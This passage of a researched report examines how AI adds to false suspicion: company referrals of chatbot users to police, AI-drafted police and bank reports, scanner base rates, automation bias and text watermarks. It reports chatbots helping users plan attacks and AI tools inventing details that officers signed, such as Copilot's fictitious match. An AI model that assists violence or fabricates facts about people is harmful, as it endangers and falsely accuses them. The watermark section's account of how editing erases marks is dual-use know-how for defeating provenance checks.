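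They also point out that chatbots help people plan attacks. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, worked with CNN on a test in which researchers posed as users interested in school shootings, bombings and assassinations. Eight of ten chatbots gave help in more than half of their responses. Perplexity helped in every response and Meta AI in 97%, while Claude was the only one that consistently discouraged the user. Security Management, which describes the test, also reports real cases, including a 16-year-old in Finland who spent months refining a manifesto and an attack plan with a chatbot before stabbing three classmates in May 2025.

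These two kinds of evidence support different remedies. The test shows that many chatbots should refuse more often, which would make them safer without a lower reporting threshold. The Finnish attack is better evidence for scanning, because months of planning leave a long record for a reviewer to find. But if nobody flagged that record, a lower threshold for referral would have changed nothing.

The stalking case was a success for referrals, but it doesn't support lowering the threshold, because the man named a victim, a place, a method and a deadline and so met the strict test. He received eight years of probation and no felony conviction, in a deal the judge accepted only because the victim agreed to it. His lawyer said he owned no guns and had been through a mental health episode.

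Those who want a higher threshold can point to the other cases. One user was angry about a refund, another was angry about a chatbot's answer, and a third says he was joking. In Korea, police launched an operation over a remark that officers judged harmless within a single visit. Venting like this must be common among the hundreds of millions of people who talk to chatbots, and unlike shouting at a computer, it leaves a written record.

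Police visits can also go wrong. Al-Sibai cites people who objected to sending armed officers to someone in a mental health crisis, and mentions a man whom police killed in 2025 during a breakdown linked to a chatbot. Al-Sibai doesn't connect that death to a company's report, and officers are not reported to have hurt anyone in the six known referrals. Their concern is reasonable, but the evidence for it comes from police encounters in general.

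A related worry is that people who know someone is reading will stop confiding, including those who most need help. 虎嗅网 compares this with the Tarasoff rule, named after a California court case, under which therapists may have to protect someone their patient threatens. But a therapist knows the patient and can ask another question before calling anyone, while an OpenAI reviewer has only the text. No study has measured how many users now keep quiet, so this effect remains a guess.

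Evidence of false accusations is weakest for fiction so far, because there is no known referral of someone who was writing a story. Novelists, playwrights and defense lawyers all write about crimes, and OpenAI accepts that its automated systems can detect a warning sign without understanding intent. The lack of known cases may mean that reviewers who see both sides of a chat recognize stories easily, or that writers who were reported haven't told anyone.

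To decide whether OpenAI should report more users, it would help to know how many accounts it has banned for violence without referring them to the police, and how many of their owners went on to hurt someone. If there were a few dozen such accounts in June 2025, reporting them all would have been a small burden for a chance of preventing the Tumbler Ridge killings. If there were fifty thousand, the police would have been overwhelmed with reports about angry and lonely people, and the future killer's file would have been one of many. OpenAI must be able to count the bans, and could presumably estimate the number of attacks with help from the police.

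For now, the known cases support faster and fuller reports more than they support a larger number of reports. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI lost track of someone it had already identified. In San Francisco, Anthropic told officers about a bomb threat the day after the bombing was supposed to happen. Anthropic's staff did tell the police when they doubted a threat, and other companies should do the same. An officer who knows about that doubt before setting out is less likely to arrive with a special unit, and police can keep the doubt on file with the person's name.

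Changing the threshold also wouldn't fix how reviewers rank cases. The Korean man named a target, a weapon and a delivery method, but he was annoyed with a chatbot. OpenAI judged that the Tumbler Ridge account showed no credible and imminent plan. Any test based on how explicit the words are will rank the Korean man's case above the Tumbler Ridge case, wherever the company sets the threshold.

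## What happens when AI writes the suspicion report itself?

In all known referrals by AI companies, the user wrote the suspicious words. But police and bank compliance offices now use AI to help write up cases, so an accusation can include details the AI made up, even if the suspect has never used a chatbot.

### How an invention becomes an observation

Someone gives a model a recording, a chat log or a search question and asks for an account. The model writes fluent prose that adds or changes a detail. An officer reads the draft, finds it plausible and signs it. The next agency then receives a police document and assumes the officer saw or checked everything in it.

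False claims in an AI-written suspicion report become harmful when someone signs it. If a chatbot claims that a man has a history of threats, most officers would look him up before believing it. In a signed report, the same claim looks as if someone has already checked. The usual result is a fact error, in which a reader believes something the AI made up about a person. Drafting software can also cause an author error by attributing one speaker's words to another.

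Police SARs are especially vulnerable because their definition rests on "observed behavior". An analyst checking whether anyone observed the behavior will see an officer's name and assume the officer did.

### The football match that never took place

The most fully documented case concerns the supporters of Maccabi Tel Aviv, an Israeli football club due to play Aston Villa in Birmingham on November 6, 2025. West Midlands Police rated the match as high-risk, with good reason, since it had intelligence that some local people were calling on others to "arm themselves". The force at first planned for Maccabi's supporters to attend, but changed its mind after an online meeting on October 1 with Dutch police, who had dealt with violence around the club's match in Amsterdam a year earlier. On October 16 the city's safety advisory group, a panel that advises the council on large events, recommended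 giving Maccabi's supporters no tickets.

The government objected publicly, and the panel met again on October 24 to reconsider. The police told it in a written report that Maccabi had last played in the UK on November 9, 2023, against West Ham United, but there was no such match. Lord Mann, the government's adviser on antisemitism, told MPs that West Ham had beaten the Greek club Olympiacos 1–0 that day, according to The JC. He added that a proper intelligence report would have included a call to London's police about how the visit went, which nobody could have made.

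The force took until January to explain the error. On December 1 its chief constable told MPs that the match had come from "social media scraping". On January 6 he said that the force did not use AI and that a Google search was to blame. Six days later he wrote to correct himself, saying that the source was Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. The Home Affairs Committee concluded in *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) that he had not misled MPs on purpose. Others in the force had already disclosed the unauthorized use of Copilot, but nobody had told him.

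The chief inspector of constabulary reviewed the evidence for the government and, in *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), listed the match and seven other inaccuracies in the October 24 report. According to the police, 500 to 600 Maccabi supporters had thrown "innocent members of the public into the river". Dutch police told the inspectors that one person, a Maccabi supporter, had gone into a canal, and that members of a pro-Palestinian group had apparently thrown him in. The police also described "serious assaults on Muslim taxi drivers", but there was only one report of an assault, on one driver.

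It is unclear how many of these errors came from AI. Cooke traced only the match to Copilot, through an employee who called it "an AI hallucination". The committee saw confidential evidence that some key claims about Amsterdam also began with a Copilot query, but its published report does not discuss them individually. At least one error was human. The police wrote that 5,000 Dutch officers had been deployed, a figure the chief constable later called a "professional assumption". The Dutch commanders said they had used 1,200, and that 5,000 was the figure for an Israeli match in Paris.

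Cooke blamed confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that fits existing beliefs. Officers who had decided that these supporters were dangerous had little reason to question an AI answer that seemed to support their view. Some of the material also never went through the force's intelligence unit, and the officer in charge of intelligence had no part in the report, so the force skipped the step most likely to catch the mistake.

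The invented match can't have caused the ban, because it first appeared eight days after the panel's decision. The Independent Office for Police Conduct, or IOPC, which investigates police misconduct in England and Wales, writes that the October 24 briefing "underpinned" the ban, but Cooke's dates make that doubtful. The committee understood that claims in an earlier document, a commander's letter of October 10, six days before the decision, had come partly from an AI search. Officers did not repeat the letter's errors when they briefed the panel on October 16, though Cooke thought they would have had those errors in mind. AI probably strengthened a case that the police had largely made already.

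The ban stood, and no Maccabi supporters attended. Four days after the decision, Maccabi had said it would refuse tickets even if the authorities lifted the ban, according to Cyprus Mail's *Maccabi Tel Aviv refuse away tickets for Aston Villa match* (2025). The committee found serious damage to trust in the force, particularly among Birmingham's Jewish residents, and the acting chief constable apologized to members of the community.

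The Irish Times' *UK home secretary has ‘no confidence’ in police chief* (2026) reported on January 14 that the home secretary, the minister responsible for policing, had publicly withdrawn her support for the chief constable. He left that month and received £57,800, according to Coventry Observer's *Ex-West Midlands Police Chief Handed £57,800 on Departure* (2026). In August the IOPC announced that it was investigating him, a senior officer and a staff member for possible gross misconduct, and two other officers for possible misconduct. It alleges that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The IOPC has not yet decided whether anyone has a case to answer.

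Police forces in England and Wales paused the use of AI in court statements over concerns about accuracy, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Police Were Found Using AI in Court Statements* (2026). Two other reports cover unproven allegations against police officers. IBTimes UK's *UK Police Officer Accused Of Using AI To Create Fake Evidence* (2026) describes a Derbyshire officer whom the force removed from frontline duties, and TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot to make decisions* (2026) concerns a senior officer's work on criminal cases.

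### Police reports drafted by AI in the US

The Birmingham employee used a general assistant without permission, but many US departments have bought software made for writing police reports. The best-known product is Draft One, from Axon, which also sells body cameras. It transcribes the camera's audio, and a language model turns the transcript into a first-person narrative with bracketed gaps for the officer to fill in. In a sample from Axon's *Comparing quality between Officer-only and Draft One report narratives*, one gap is for the reason a driver got a warning instead of a citation. The officer then edits the text and submits it.

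Police departments set different limits on Draft One, AI software that writes police reports. In 2024, Oklahoma City used it only for minor incidents without an arrest, while Lafayette, Indiana, allowed it for any case, according to Popular Science's *Cops are using AI software to write police reports*.

Because the model works from sound, it misses whatever the officer saw but did not say aloud, as a deputy chief in Anchorage pointed out in remarks quoted by EFF, a digital rights group. It can also misinterpret the words it picks up. Westword, a Denver newspaper, asked how the software would distinguish a suspect's "yeah" that means "I'm listening" from one that admits an allegation, and how it would handle a sarcastic "Yeah right, I killed him". If the narrative turned either remark into an admission, the report would be false even though the suspect had said the words. The underlying speech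 recognition can also mishear or invent words, as it does in people's own phone records.

Such an error is difficult to find afterward because Draft One was designed not to save its first draft, and EFF found no record of which parts the AI wrote and which the officer added. A defense lawyer who doubts the phrase "he became aggressive" could compare it with the video, but couldn't learn whether the officer wrote it or left it in from the AI's draft. This matters in court because a lawyer can question the officer about a memory but not about why a model generated particular words.

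Utah and California now require police to label reports written with AI. California's law, in force since January 2026, also requires departments to keep the first draft for as long as they keep the final report. The label warns readers to be careful, but they need the saved draft to find out where a sentence came from.

#### What a federal judge saw

The most prominent US criticism concerns ChatGPT, which was never meant for police reports. In November 2025 Judge Sara Ellis issued an opinion on immigration agents' use of force around Chicago. In a footnote, she described body camera footage of an agent who gave ChatGPT a brief sentence and several images, then asked it to compile a narrative for a report. Ellis had found discrepancies between the official accounts and the footage. She wrote that using ChatGPT this way undermined the agents' credibility and "may explain the inaccuracy of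 these reports", according to Lauer (2025), in *ICE agents using AI ‘may explain the inaccuracy of these reports’*.

The word "may" is important because Ellis described at least one recorded use of ChatGPT but did not trace particular errors to it. The AI Incident Database goes further, describing multiple AI-assisted reports that conflicted with video.

Even one such report is troubling, though, because courts judge force largely by what the officer perceived at that moment, and a model given one sentence and some pictures has no access to that. It can only fill the gap with what usually happens in such scenes. Since force is usually justified by a threat from the other person, an invented justification is likely to be a false accusation as well.

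#### How accurate are the drafts?

There is less evidence on accuracy than the spread of these tools would suggest. In the most direct test, 92 senior officers, who had spent an average of about 22 years approving reports, rated 80 reports without knowing which 20 AI had helped write. Adams, a criminologist and former police officer, and his colleagues found no reliable difference in overall quality, but the officers rated the AI-assisted reports lower on accuracy. According to the ACLU, that accuracy gap would move an average report from the 50th percentile to about the 36th.

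This result is weaker than it looks. The ratings measure how accurate a report seemed to a reader, not how many errors it contained when checked against the footage. The researchers also tested six qualities. If those were independent and AI made no difference to any of them, at least one would still reach the reported level of significance (p = 0.038) about a fifth of the time. AI did worse on all six, but a reviewer who dislikes a report will probably mark it down on several at once, so the six results are not separate pieces of evidence.

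The findings about supervision are more worrying. The reviewers did no better than chance at guessing which reports involved AI. They approved about 22% of each kind, even though they scored the AI-assisted ones as less complete. A department therefore can't count on a sergeant to know which reports to check for AI mistakes.

Software that analyzes video as well as audio could fix some omissions, but it adds its own errors. Mustafa and Husain (2026), in *From Weapons to Events*, ran four AI pipelines on 27 publicly released recordings from British police cameras, 118 minutes in all. Between 13.6% and 29.5% of the events the software reported had no support in the recording. It also failed to identify the right speaker for 27.7% to 47.6% of spoken lines, counting lines it missed altogether.

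Most of the clips came from news outlets and showed unusually serious incidents, and no police force has used these pipelines, so the rates can't be applied to ordinary patrols. The type of error still matters. Mustafa and Husain consider attributing another person's threat to a suspect one of the worst outcomes, and every pipeline had the most trouble analyzing recordings full of shouting, where threats are most likely.

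### Bank reports

Banks file millions of suspicious activity reports a year, each with a written narrative, so they are also tempted to automate the writing. The US rule on these reports does not specify who or what may write the narrative. In 2018, FinCEN and the federal banking agencies encouraged banks to try new methods, including AI, and said that a failed pilot would not in itself draw criticism. That statement came before modern chatbots, and banks remain responsible for what they file. Regulators do not appear to have published any test of the accuracy of AI-drafted narratives, so any estimate has to rely on an analogy with police reports.

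Banks have the advantage that software can check every amount, date and account number in a narrative against the ledger, but it can't check the sentences that explain why the payments look wrong. Suppose a bank's model writes that a customer "could not explain" a series of transfers, when nobody had asked her. One legal ground for filing is that the bank knows of no reasonable explanation, so the invented sentence would supply that ground. She would have no chance to object, because the bank isn't allowed to tell her about the report, whereas the Dutch police could read the Birmingham claims in a newspaper and deny them.

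### When one error looks like four

A false detail becomes more convincing as agencies copy it. In an invented example, two neighbors argue beside a row of garages, and an officer's camera records one of them shouting "I'll burn the lot down." The drafting software attributes the line to the other man, and the officer signs the report without noticing. A fusion center analyst uses it to write a police SAR. An analyst in the next county summarizes the SAR in a bulletin, and the school district where the misquoted man works as a caretaker copies the bulletin into its own security file. Six months later, a detective searches for his name and finds records from four organizations, all based on the same error.

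Suppose the detective first thinks there is a 1% chance that the man made such a threat, and that a report of one is ten times as likely if he did as if he didn't. One report raises the chance to about 9%. Four independent reports would raise it to 99%. But these four all depend on one mistake by one program, so the chance is still about 9%.

Duplicate tips like the ones Meta sent to NCMEC can mislead in the same way, but their identical wording at least makes them easier to recognize. When each agency has AI summarize the previous agency's report, the wording changes every time and the copies start to look like separate accounts. A reader then can't tell from the number of records how many witnesses there were.

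Something similar happened in Birmingham without any databases. Claims about Amsterdam appeared in the commander's letter, the October 24 report, the force's media messages, a letter to MPs and the chief constable's evidence to Parliament. The elected commissioner who oversees the force told MPs he was "satisfied" with the chief constable's confidence in the intelligence, while quoting from a Dutch report that contradicted it. Each repetition came from the same force, so the repetition didn't confirm the claims. If every copy had named its original source, readers could have seen this quickly, and naming the source is much easier than correcting the copies later.

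### The case for AI drafting

Supporters of these tools can fairly reply that people write bad reports too. Most of the errors Cooke listed have no public link to AI, and a human investigator's bias better explains them as a whole. An officer who writes poorly can also harm an innocent person by leaving out facts that would clear them.

Vendors' main claim is that AI saves time. Some have advertised reductions of 80% to 90% in time spent on reports, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*. Police in Fort Collins, Colorado, reported an 82% reduction to Axon, but that figure was based on officers' own estimates, as Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops’ Work?* explains. *No man’s hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomized trial with 85 patrol officers, in which Draft One did not make them faster. Anchorage's police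 also found no time savings. In a survey after a trial of AI report writing, described in *Writing at the speed of hype* (Boehme, Adams and colleagues, 2025), 48% of the officers who had used the tool reported saving time. Officers may find editing less tedious than writing and remember it as taking less time.

The evidence on quality is more mixed. Supervisors in the same survey thought reports had become better and more complete, whereas the blind reviewers scored AI-assisted reports as less complete. The blind test deserves more weight because its reviewers couldn't be influenced by knowing that their department had adopted a new tool. The bracketed prompts might still lead officers to add facts that would otherwise go unrecorded, but nobody seems to have measured how often officers answer them carefully.

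*Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (2025) describes a system on trial with 326 police agencies. The system's developers say it standardizes reports and helps protect suspects' rights, and they cite promising early feedback from the trial. Standard wording makes reports easier to compare, but it can also make a doubtful account read like a solid one.

In Britain, Hertfordshire Constabulary tried a tool that drafts witness statements from video interviews with victims of domestic abuse, and later stopped the trial. *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence* (Walley and Glasspoole-Bird, 2025) found that the tool helped officers who struggled with writing, while experienced officers wrote better statements without it. The drafts contained small omissions and errors, including invented details, and used words that witnesses don't normally use. Extra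 checking canceled out some of the time saved. Adams, quoted by the ACLU, puts the net effect at 18.5 more minutes per incident.

Those results are for early versions, and the Hertfordshire developers had a second version ready before the evaluation came out. Language models have improved a great deal since 2024, so today's tools may not be as slow or inaccurate. Officers still need to check the output of better models, but they may be less inclined to do so.

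The Hertfordshire tool let officers see where parts of a statement came from, and the witness had to agree to the final text before signing it. These checks would help with false accusations whatever the model's error rate. Suspects don't get to approve police reports, so the nearest equivalent would be to link each claim about the suspect to the moment in the recording that supports it, and to keep those links in every copy sent to another agency.

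## How many false accusations could machine-written text add?

Nobody has counted the people who came under suspicion because of AI-generated text, so the number can only be estimated from assumptions. Most of these assumptions are guesses, but the calculation shows which ones most affect the estimate.

### Why precision falls when danger is rare

Precision depends on the base rate (π), the share of dangerous accounts that the system catches (s) and the false positive rate (f). A fraction πs of all accounts is then dangerous and flagged, and a fraction (1 − π)f is harmless and flagged, so:

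precision = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

If π is tiny, f has to be about as small as πs before even half the flags are right.

One published test provides all three inputs, but for self-harm, not threats. In *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026), clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot, without seeing the results of an AI model that screened them. Six conversations (1%) involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The model flagged all six and five of the other 594, so its precision was 6 out of 11, or 55%.

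Now suppose a model with the same error rates screened 100 million accounts, of which 100 were dangerous. It would flag those 100 and about 840,000 harmless ones. Its precision would fall to 0.01% because dangerous accounts would be 10,000 times rarer than before.

### An illustrative example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. An online service scans 100 million accounts, 100 of which belong to people planning violence. The scanner catches 80 of them and wrongly flags one harmless account in 10,000, or about 10,000 accounts. Of its roughly 10,080 flags, 80 are correct, a precision of 0.8%.

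Next, suppose 20% of the accounts hold machine-written text, such as the playwright's monologue, and the scanner flags one in 2,000 of those accounts because of that text. That adds another 10,000 false flags and halves the precision to 0.4%.

People then review the flags. In the illustration, they refer 90% of the real cases, 5% of the ordinary false flags, and 20% of the false flags caused by machine-written text. That last rate is higher because an ordinary false flag often turns out to be a joke or a song lyric once someone reads it, while a machine-written villain's monologue still reads like a threat. Machine-written text raises the number of false referrals from 500 to 2,500, alongside 72 real ones, so the share of referrals that are correct falls from about one in eight to about one in 36.

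| Illustrative stage | Real cases | Ordinary false cases | False cases from machine-written text | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | 80 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.4% |
| Referrals after review | 72 | 500 | 2,000 | 2.8% |
| Referrals if a provenance signal is also used | 72 | 500 | 500 | 6.7% |

The last row assumes that a provenance signal (technical evidence of where a text came from) clears three quarters of the machine-text flags before review, leaving 1,000 false referrals. The row also assumes that the signal never clears a real case, which is optimistic because someone who had a chatbot write a genuine threat would have the same evidence of machine authorship as the playwright.

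### Which assumption matters most?

The number of false referrals caused by machine-written text is the product of four factors: the number of accounts scanned, the share that hold such text, the rate at which the scanner flags those accounts for it, and the share of those flags that reviewers refer. The uncertainty in the estimate depends on how far each factor could plausibly be from its illustrative value.

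The table changes one assumption at a time, without a provenance signal. The starting point is always 2,500 false referrals and 72 real ones.

| Illustrative assumption | Starting value | Lower value | Higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate for machine-written text | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 20,000: 700 false | 1 in 200: 20,500 false |
| Accounts holding machine-written text | 20% | 5%: 1,000 false | 80%: 8,500 false |
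| Ordinary false positive rate | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000: 2,050 false | 1 in 1,000: 7,000 false |
| Machine-text flags that reviewers pass on | 20% | 5%: 1,000 false | 60%: 6,500 false |
| Ordinary false flags that reviewers pass on | 5% | 1%: 2,100 false | 20%: 4,000 false |
| Dangerous accounts | 100 | 3: 2 real | 1,000: 720 real |
| Dangerous accounts caught | 80% | 40%: 36 real | 100%: 90 real |
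| Real cases that reviewers pass on | 90% | 50%: 40 real | 100%: 80 real |

The number of false referrals depends most on how often the classifier flags machine-written text. That rate is also the hardest to measure, because the usual classifier tests would count the flag on the playwright's monologue as correct.

In the last three rows, the number of false referrals stays at 2,500, but the chance that any one referral is right changes. If three of the 100 million accounts were dangerous, that chance would be below one in a thousand.

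### What researchers have measured

The lower value for dangerous accounts comes from Sageman (2021), *The Implication of Terrorism's Extremely Low Base Rate*, which estimates about three new global neojihadi terrorists per 100 million people a year in the West. That covers only one kind of violence, so a scanner for all threats would have more to find. Nobody seems to have published a base rate for violent plans among chatbot users, or the share of those plans that a scanner catches.

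False positive rates are easier to find, and most are far higher than the illustrative one in 10,000. The Ash screening model's rate was about one in 119. A police face-recognition system in Wales flagged 2,470 people as potential criminals and was wrong about 2,297 of them, according to Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms*. Its precision was 7%, though it checked faces, not text.

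If ordinary false positives were as common as in the Ash test, there would be about 42,000 false referrals without machine-written text, and the 2,000 it adds would raise the total by only about 5%. The proportional increase is largest for scanners that otherwise produce few false positives.

There is no published flag rate for machine-written text, but there are signs that it could be high. In tests described in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), OpenAI's moderation tool flagged a good deal of educational, historical and news material as violent and blocked summaries of films containing violence. Chatbots write a lot of this kind of text. Measuring the rate properly would require comparing flags on similar accounts with and without machine-written text.

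Scanners that combine many weak signals may be even more sensitive. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, considers a system that tracks 1,000 attributes of each person, such as places visited or payments made. An innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching a suspicious pattern on each attribute, so the average innocent person matches five by chance. If the system flags anyone who matches at least 15, three times that average, it would flag about 226 innocent people per million.

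If machine-written text raised the average from five accidental matches to six, the same formula would give about 1,400 false alerts per million, six times as many. Pollanen also assumes that matches occur independently, but an AI agent's matches would not. The farmer's agent, for example, could produce several matches from a single errand by searching for stump remover, writing to three suppliers and placing an order.

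OpenAI reported just over 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, so it can't have made the 2,500 false ones in the example, even though ChatGPT has several times as many users as the example has accounts. Its scanning, its review or both must be much stricter than in the example. The example better fits services that pass on many weak alerts, such as school monitoring software.

OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots and linked to two news reports, which Rijo describes. One covers the Florida stalking case. The other covers a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing with ChatGPT, over two months, how to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police. Brazilian authorities held him for 54 days and released him on August 13 with an electronic tag. His lawyer denies his guilt and says OpenAI handed over only his side of the chat. Police arrested the Florida man in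 May, and the farmer's detention must have begun in June, so both cases predate the quarter in question and don't show how many of the 200 referrals were right.

### How far do reviewers defer to an alert?

No company has published the share of false flags that its threat reviewers pass on. The closest figure is from banks, where about 4% of alerts in 2017 led to a suspicious activity report, but that figure covers true and false alerts together.

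A related problem is automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system and discount evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's influence on doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists graded mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct grades fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

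Other experiments found smaller effects from wrong AI advice. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, wrong feedback lowered participants' accuracy by 4.8 percentage points and students' accuracy by 9.6 points. In a simulated steering task in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people followed bad advice in 56.6% of trials and good advice in 75.3%, so they noticed some of the errors.

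Figures like that 56.6% overstate deference, because people make some of the same mistakes unaided. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* includes a comparison with unaided doctors, which many studies lack. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, doctors who saw it gave the same wrong diagnosis in 56.9% of consultations, compared with 40.4% for doctors who never saw it. The difference could be due to chance.

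Who the reviewers are also matters. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Several of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did something close to their real job.

The best evidence from a live system suggests that human reviewers can catch some of the software's mistakes. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examines a child-welfare hotline where a fault caused the software to show staff some wrong risk scores. Staff were more likely to override a recommendation to investigate when the score behind it was wrong. This counts against the broad claim in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that human oversight is unlikely to protect people from harmful automated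 decisions. But the hotline staff could compare the score with what they heard on the call, while an employee who reads four sentences from a notes app has nothing to compare them with.

None of these percentages can replace the 5% or 20% in the illustration. The radiologists first saw ten correct suggestions in a row, which taught them to trust the system, whereas a reviewer whose flags are nearly all false will soon learn to distrust them. That distrust protects innocent people but makes the reviewer more likely to dismiss the one real case.

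Two simple measures reduce deference to AI. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, volunteers sorted images with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Those told that it was wrong 20% of the time made errors on 13% of the misleading images, compared with 20% for those given the same rate as "right 80% of the time" and 29% for those told nothing. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, trainee teachers were also harder to mislead if they made their own judgment before they saw the AI's advice.

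Threat reviewers should probably adopt both, but neither would help the playwright much. An employee who had never seen an alert and judged his monologue independently would still conclude that it was a threat. Deference explains why reviewers accept a mistaken flag on harmless-looking text, but the monologue does look dangerous, so the reviewer needs to know where it came from.

### Could better AI review outweigh the added errors?

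The AI that fills accounts with alarming fiction may also make scanners much better at reading, so false accusations could fall overall. In the illustration, this depends on whether scanners also improve on machine-written text. If a better scanner made both ordinary false flags and those from machine-written text five times rarer, there would be 500 false referrals, the same as before machine-written text arrived. Any further improvement would bring the number below that. But if the scanner removed only ordinary false flags, even removing all of them would leave the 2,000 false referrals from machine-written text.

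There is good evidence that scanners are improving. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) tests software that looks for psychologically risky patterns in chats. People checked every flag by hand and found that 65.6% were correct for a simple statistical model, 88.4% for a large language model, and 96.6% for a cascade of detectors. The share of wrong flags fell tenfold from the simple model to the cascade.

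The same study's results on role-play give reason for doubt. In one set of chats, the language model flagged 26.7% for a chatbot's claim to have a physical body. Of the flagged chats, 77.1% contained stage directions between asterisks, the usual way to narrate actions in role-play. The researchers suspect that the model took the pretence literally, though they would need more human checks to be sure. If they are right, the same kind of error about meaning could lead a threat detector to flag a playwright.

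Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma (2026) also found in *AICompanionBench* that most models tended to label harmless chats as harmful. They tested 20 models on 2,123 conversations with Replika, a companion chatbot, and the best agreed with the human labels 86% of the time. They had picked chats that several smaller models had flagged, so these were harder than average. But the person who labeled the chats revised the labels after looking at the models' answers, which may have raised the models' scores. Newer models may do better.

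Buyers of such software can't rely on a single score. In *OrgForge-IT* (2026), a simulated search for employees who threaten their own company, two models had the same F1 score, 0.80. F1 combines precision with the share of real cases caught. One model had a false positive rate of 2.1% and escalated three people, while the other had a rate of 81.3% and escalated 41.

Growth in the volume of data can also offset improvements in software. According to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), false alarm rates in network security fell about tenfold in nearly twenty years, while the volume of data grew by much more.

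The optimistic view is most likely to be right about AI companies, because their scanners can read the request as well as the reply, while a notes app or a school has only the pasted text. A more capable model might guess from the style that a monologue is fiction, but it couldn't confirm this without seeing the request.

### Does the same arithmetic apply to known files?

Programs that match known images of child abuse do far better than 0.4%, as supporters of scanning can rightly point out. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI sent reports to NCMEC at roughly 300 times the rate of its later police referrals over threats. Those reports are not confirmed cases, but they suggest there is much more to find.

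But most of the advantage comes from the lower false positive rate. If Microsoft's scans wrongly flag one in a million harmless files, their illustrative precision is 73%. At the threat example's rate of one in 10,000, it would be under 3%. Hash matching can achieve the lower rate because it doesn't interpret anything, and machine-written prose adds almost nothing to its errors.

That protection doesn't apply when software judges conversations. Meta's reports of inappropriate interactions with children go to NCMEC alongside reports of known images, but they are more like threat detection. German police found 52% of NCMEC's reports relevant, and that figure covers both kinds, so it is a poor guide to how often a scanner would be right about a threat in someone's notes.

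## Can technical marks and detectors show that a machine wrote a text?

The illustrative calculation for threat scanning assumed that a provenance signal could clear three quarters of the false flags caused by machine-written text. Four kinds of evidence might do that: a watermark in the words, a signed note attached to a file, the AI company's own log, and software that analyzes style. Only the log is likely to work for the playwright's monologue, which is four sentences in a notes app.

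### Text watermarks

A chatbot writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, normally using a random number to choose among several acceptable candidates. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and", where either "overcast" or "grey" would fit. A watermarking system replaces the random number with one computed from a secret key and the preceding few words. Readers don't notice because the word choice still varies from sentence to sentence. Anyone who has the key can repeat the calculation on the text and count how often its words match the ones the calculation favors.

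Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google has used in its Gemini chatbot since 2024. SynthID-Text draws several candidate words, gives each a score that depends on a key, and runs a knockout tournament in which the higher score wins (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026, *Watermarks Without Verification*). The detector recomputes the scores for a whole passage and averages them.

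A simplified example shows why length matters so much. Suppose the key labels every possible next word "heads" or "tails". A person who doesn't know the key will choose a "heads" word about half the time. Suppose the watermark raises that share to just 60% in machine text, because at many points only one word makes sense and the key can't affect the choice. To wrongly flag no more than 1% of human texts, the tester has to flag a text only if it has so many heads that a fair coin would reach that number no more than 1% of the time.

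| Illustrative passage | Heads needed to report a mark | Heads expected in marked text | Chance of finding the mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 words | 34 | 30 | 16% |
| 200 words | 117 | 120 | 69% |
| 400 words | 224 | 240 | 95% |

A weaker nudge takes more text to detect. By the same arithmetic, a coin weighted 51 to 49 would need about 13,500 tosses to have an even chance of passing the 1% test. *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*, an alert from the law firm ArentFox Schiff, compares a watermark to such a coin but says that the bias shows after hundreds of tosses.

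OpenAI's watermark detector found about 80% of marked 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token ones at a 1% false positive target (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*). Nemecek and colleagues ran the public version of SynthID-Text on two open models and detected far fewer, 39% at 200 tokens and 56% to 59% at 400. On computer code, detection was barely better than chance. The two sets of figures come from different systems, texts and detectors, so they don't show that OpenAI's method is better. OpenAI says its method matched or beat the alternatives it tried, but it published no numbers for the comparison.

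Editing weakens the signal because the watermark exists only in the words the model chose. When someone replaces a word, the next few words may also stop matching, since each word's match depends on the words before it. OpenAI's detection rate fell to 17% when a quarter of the words were changed. Translating the text into another language replaces every word, which removes the mark. The signal is also weak before any editing in facts and fixed phrases, where the model has little choice of words.

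The test is therefore nearly useless for the playwright. At 50 words in the example, finding a mark would be good evidence that the chatbot wrote the monologue, raising the odds about sixteenfold. But the test would miss the mark 84% of the time, and finding nothing would lower the odds by only 15%. An investigator who treated a negative result as proof that the playwright wrote the monologue himself would be making an author error that the test seemed to support.

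#### Which mistake does the test risk?

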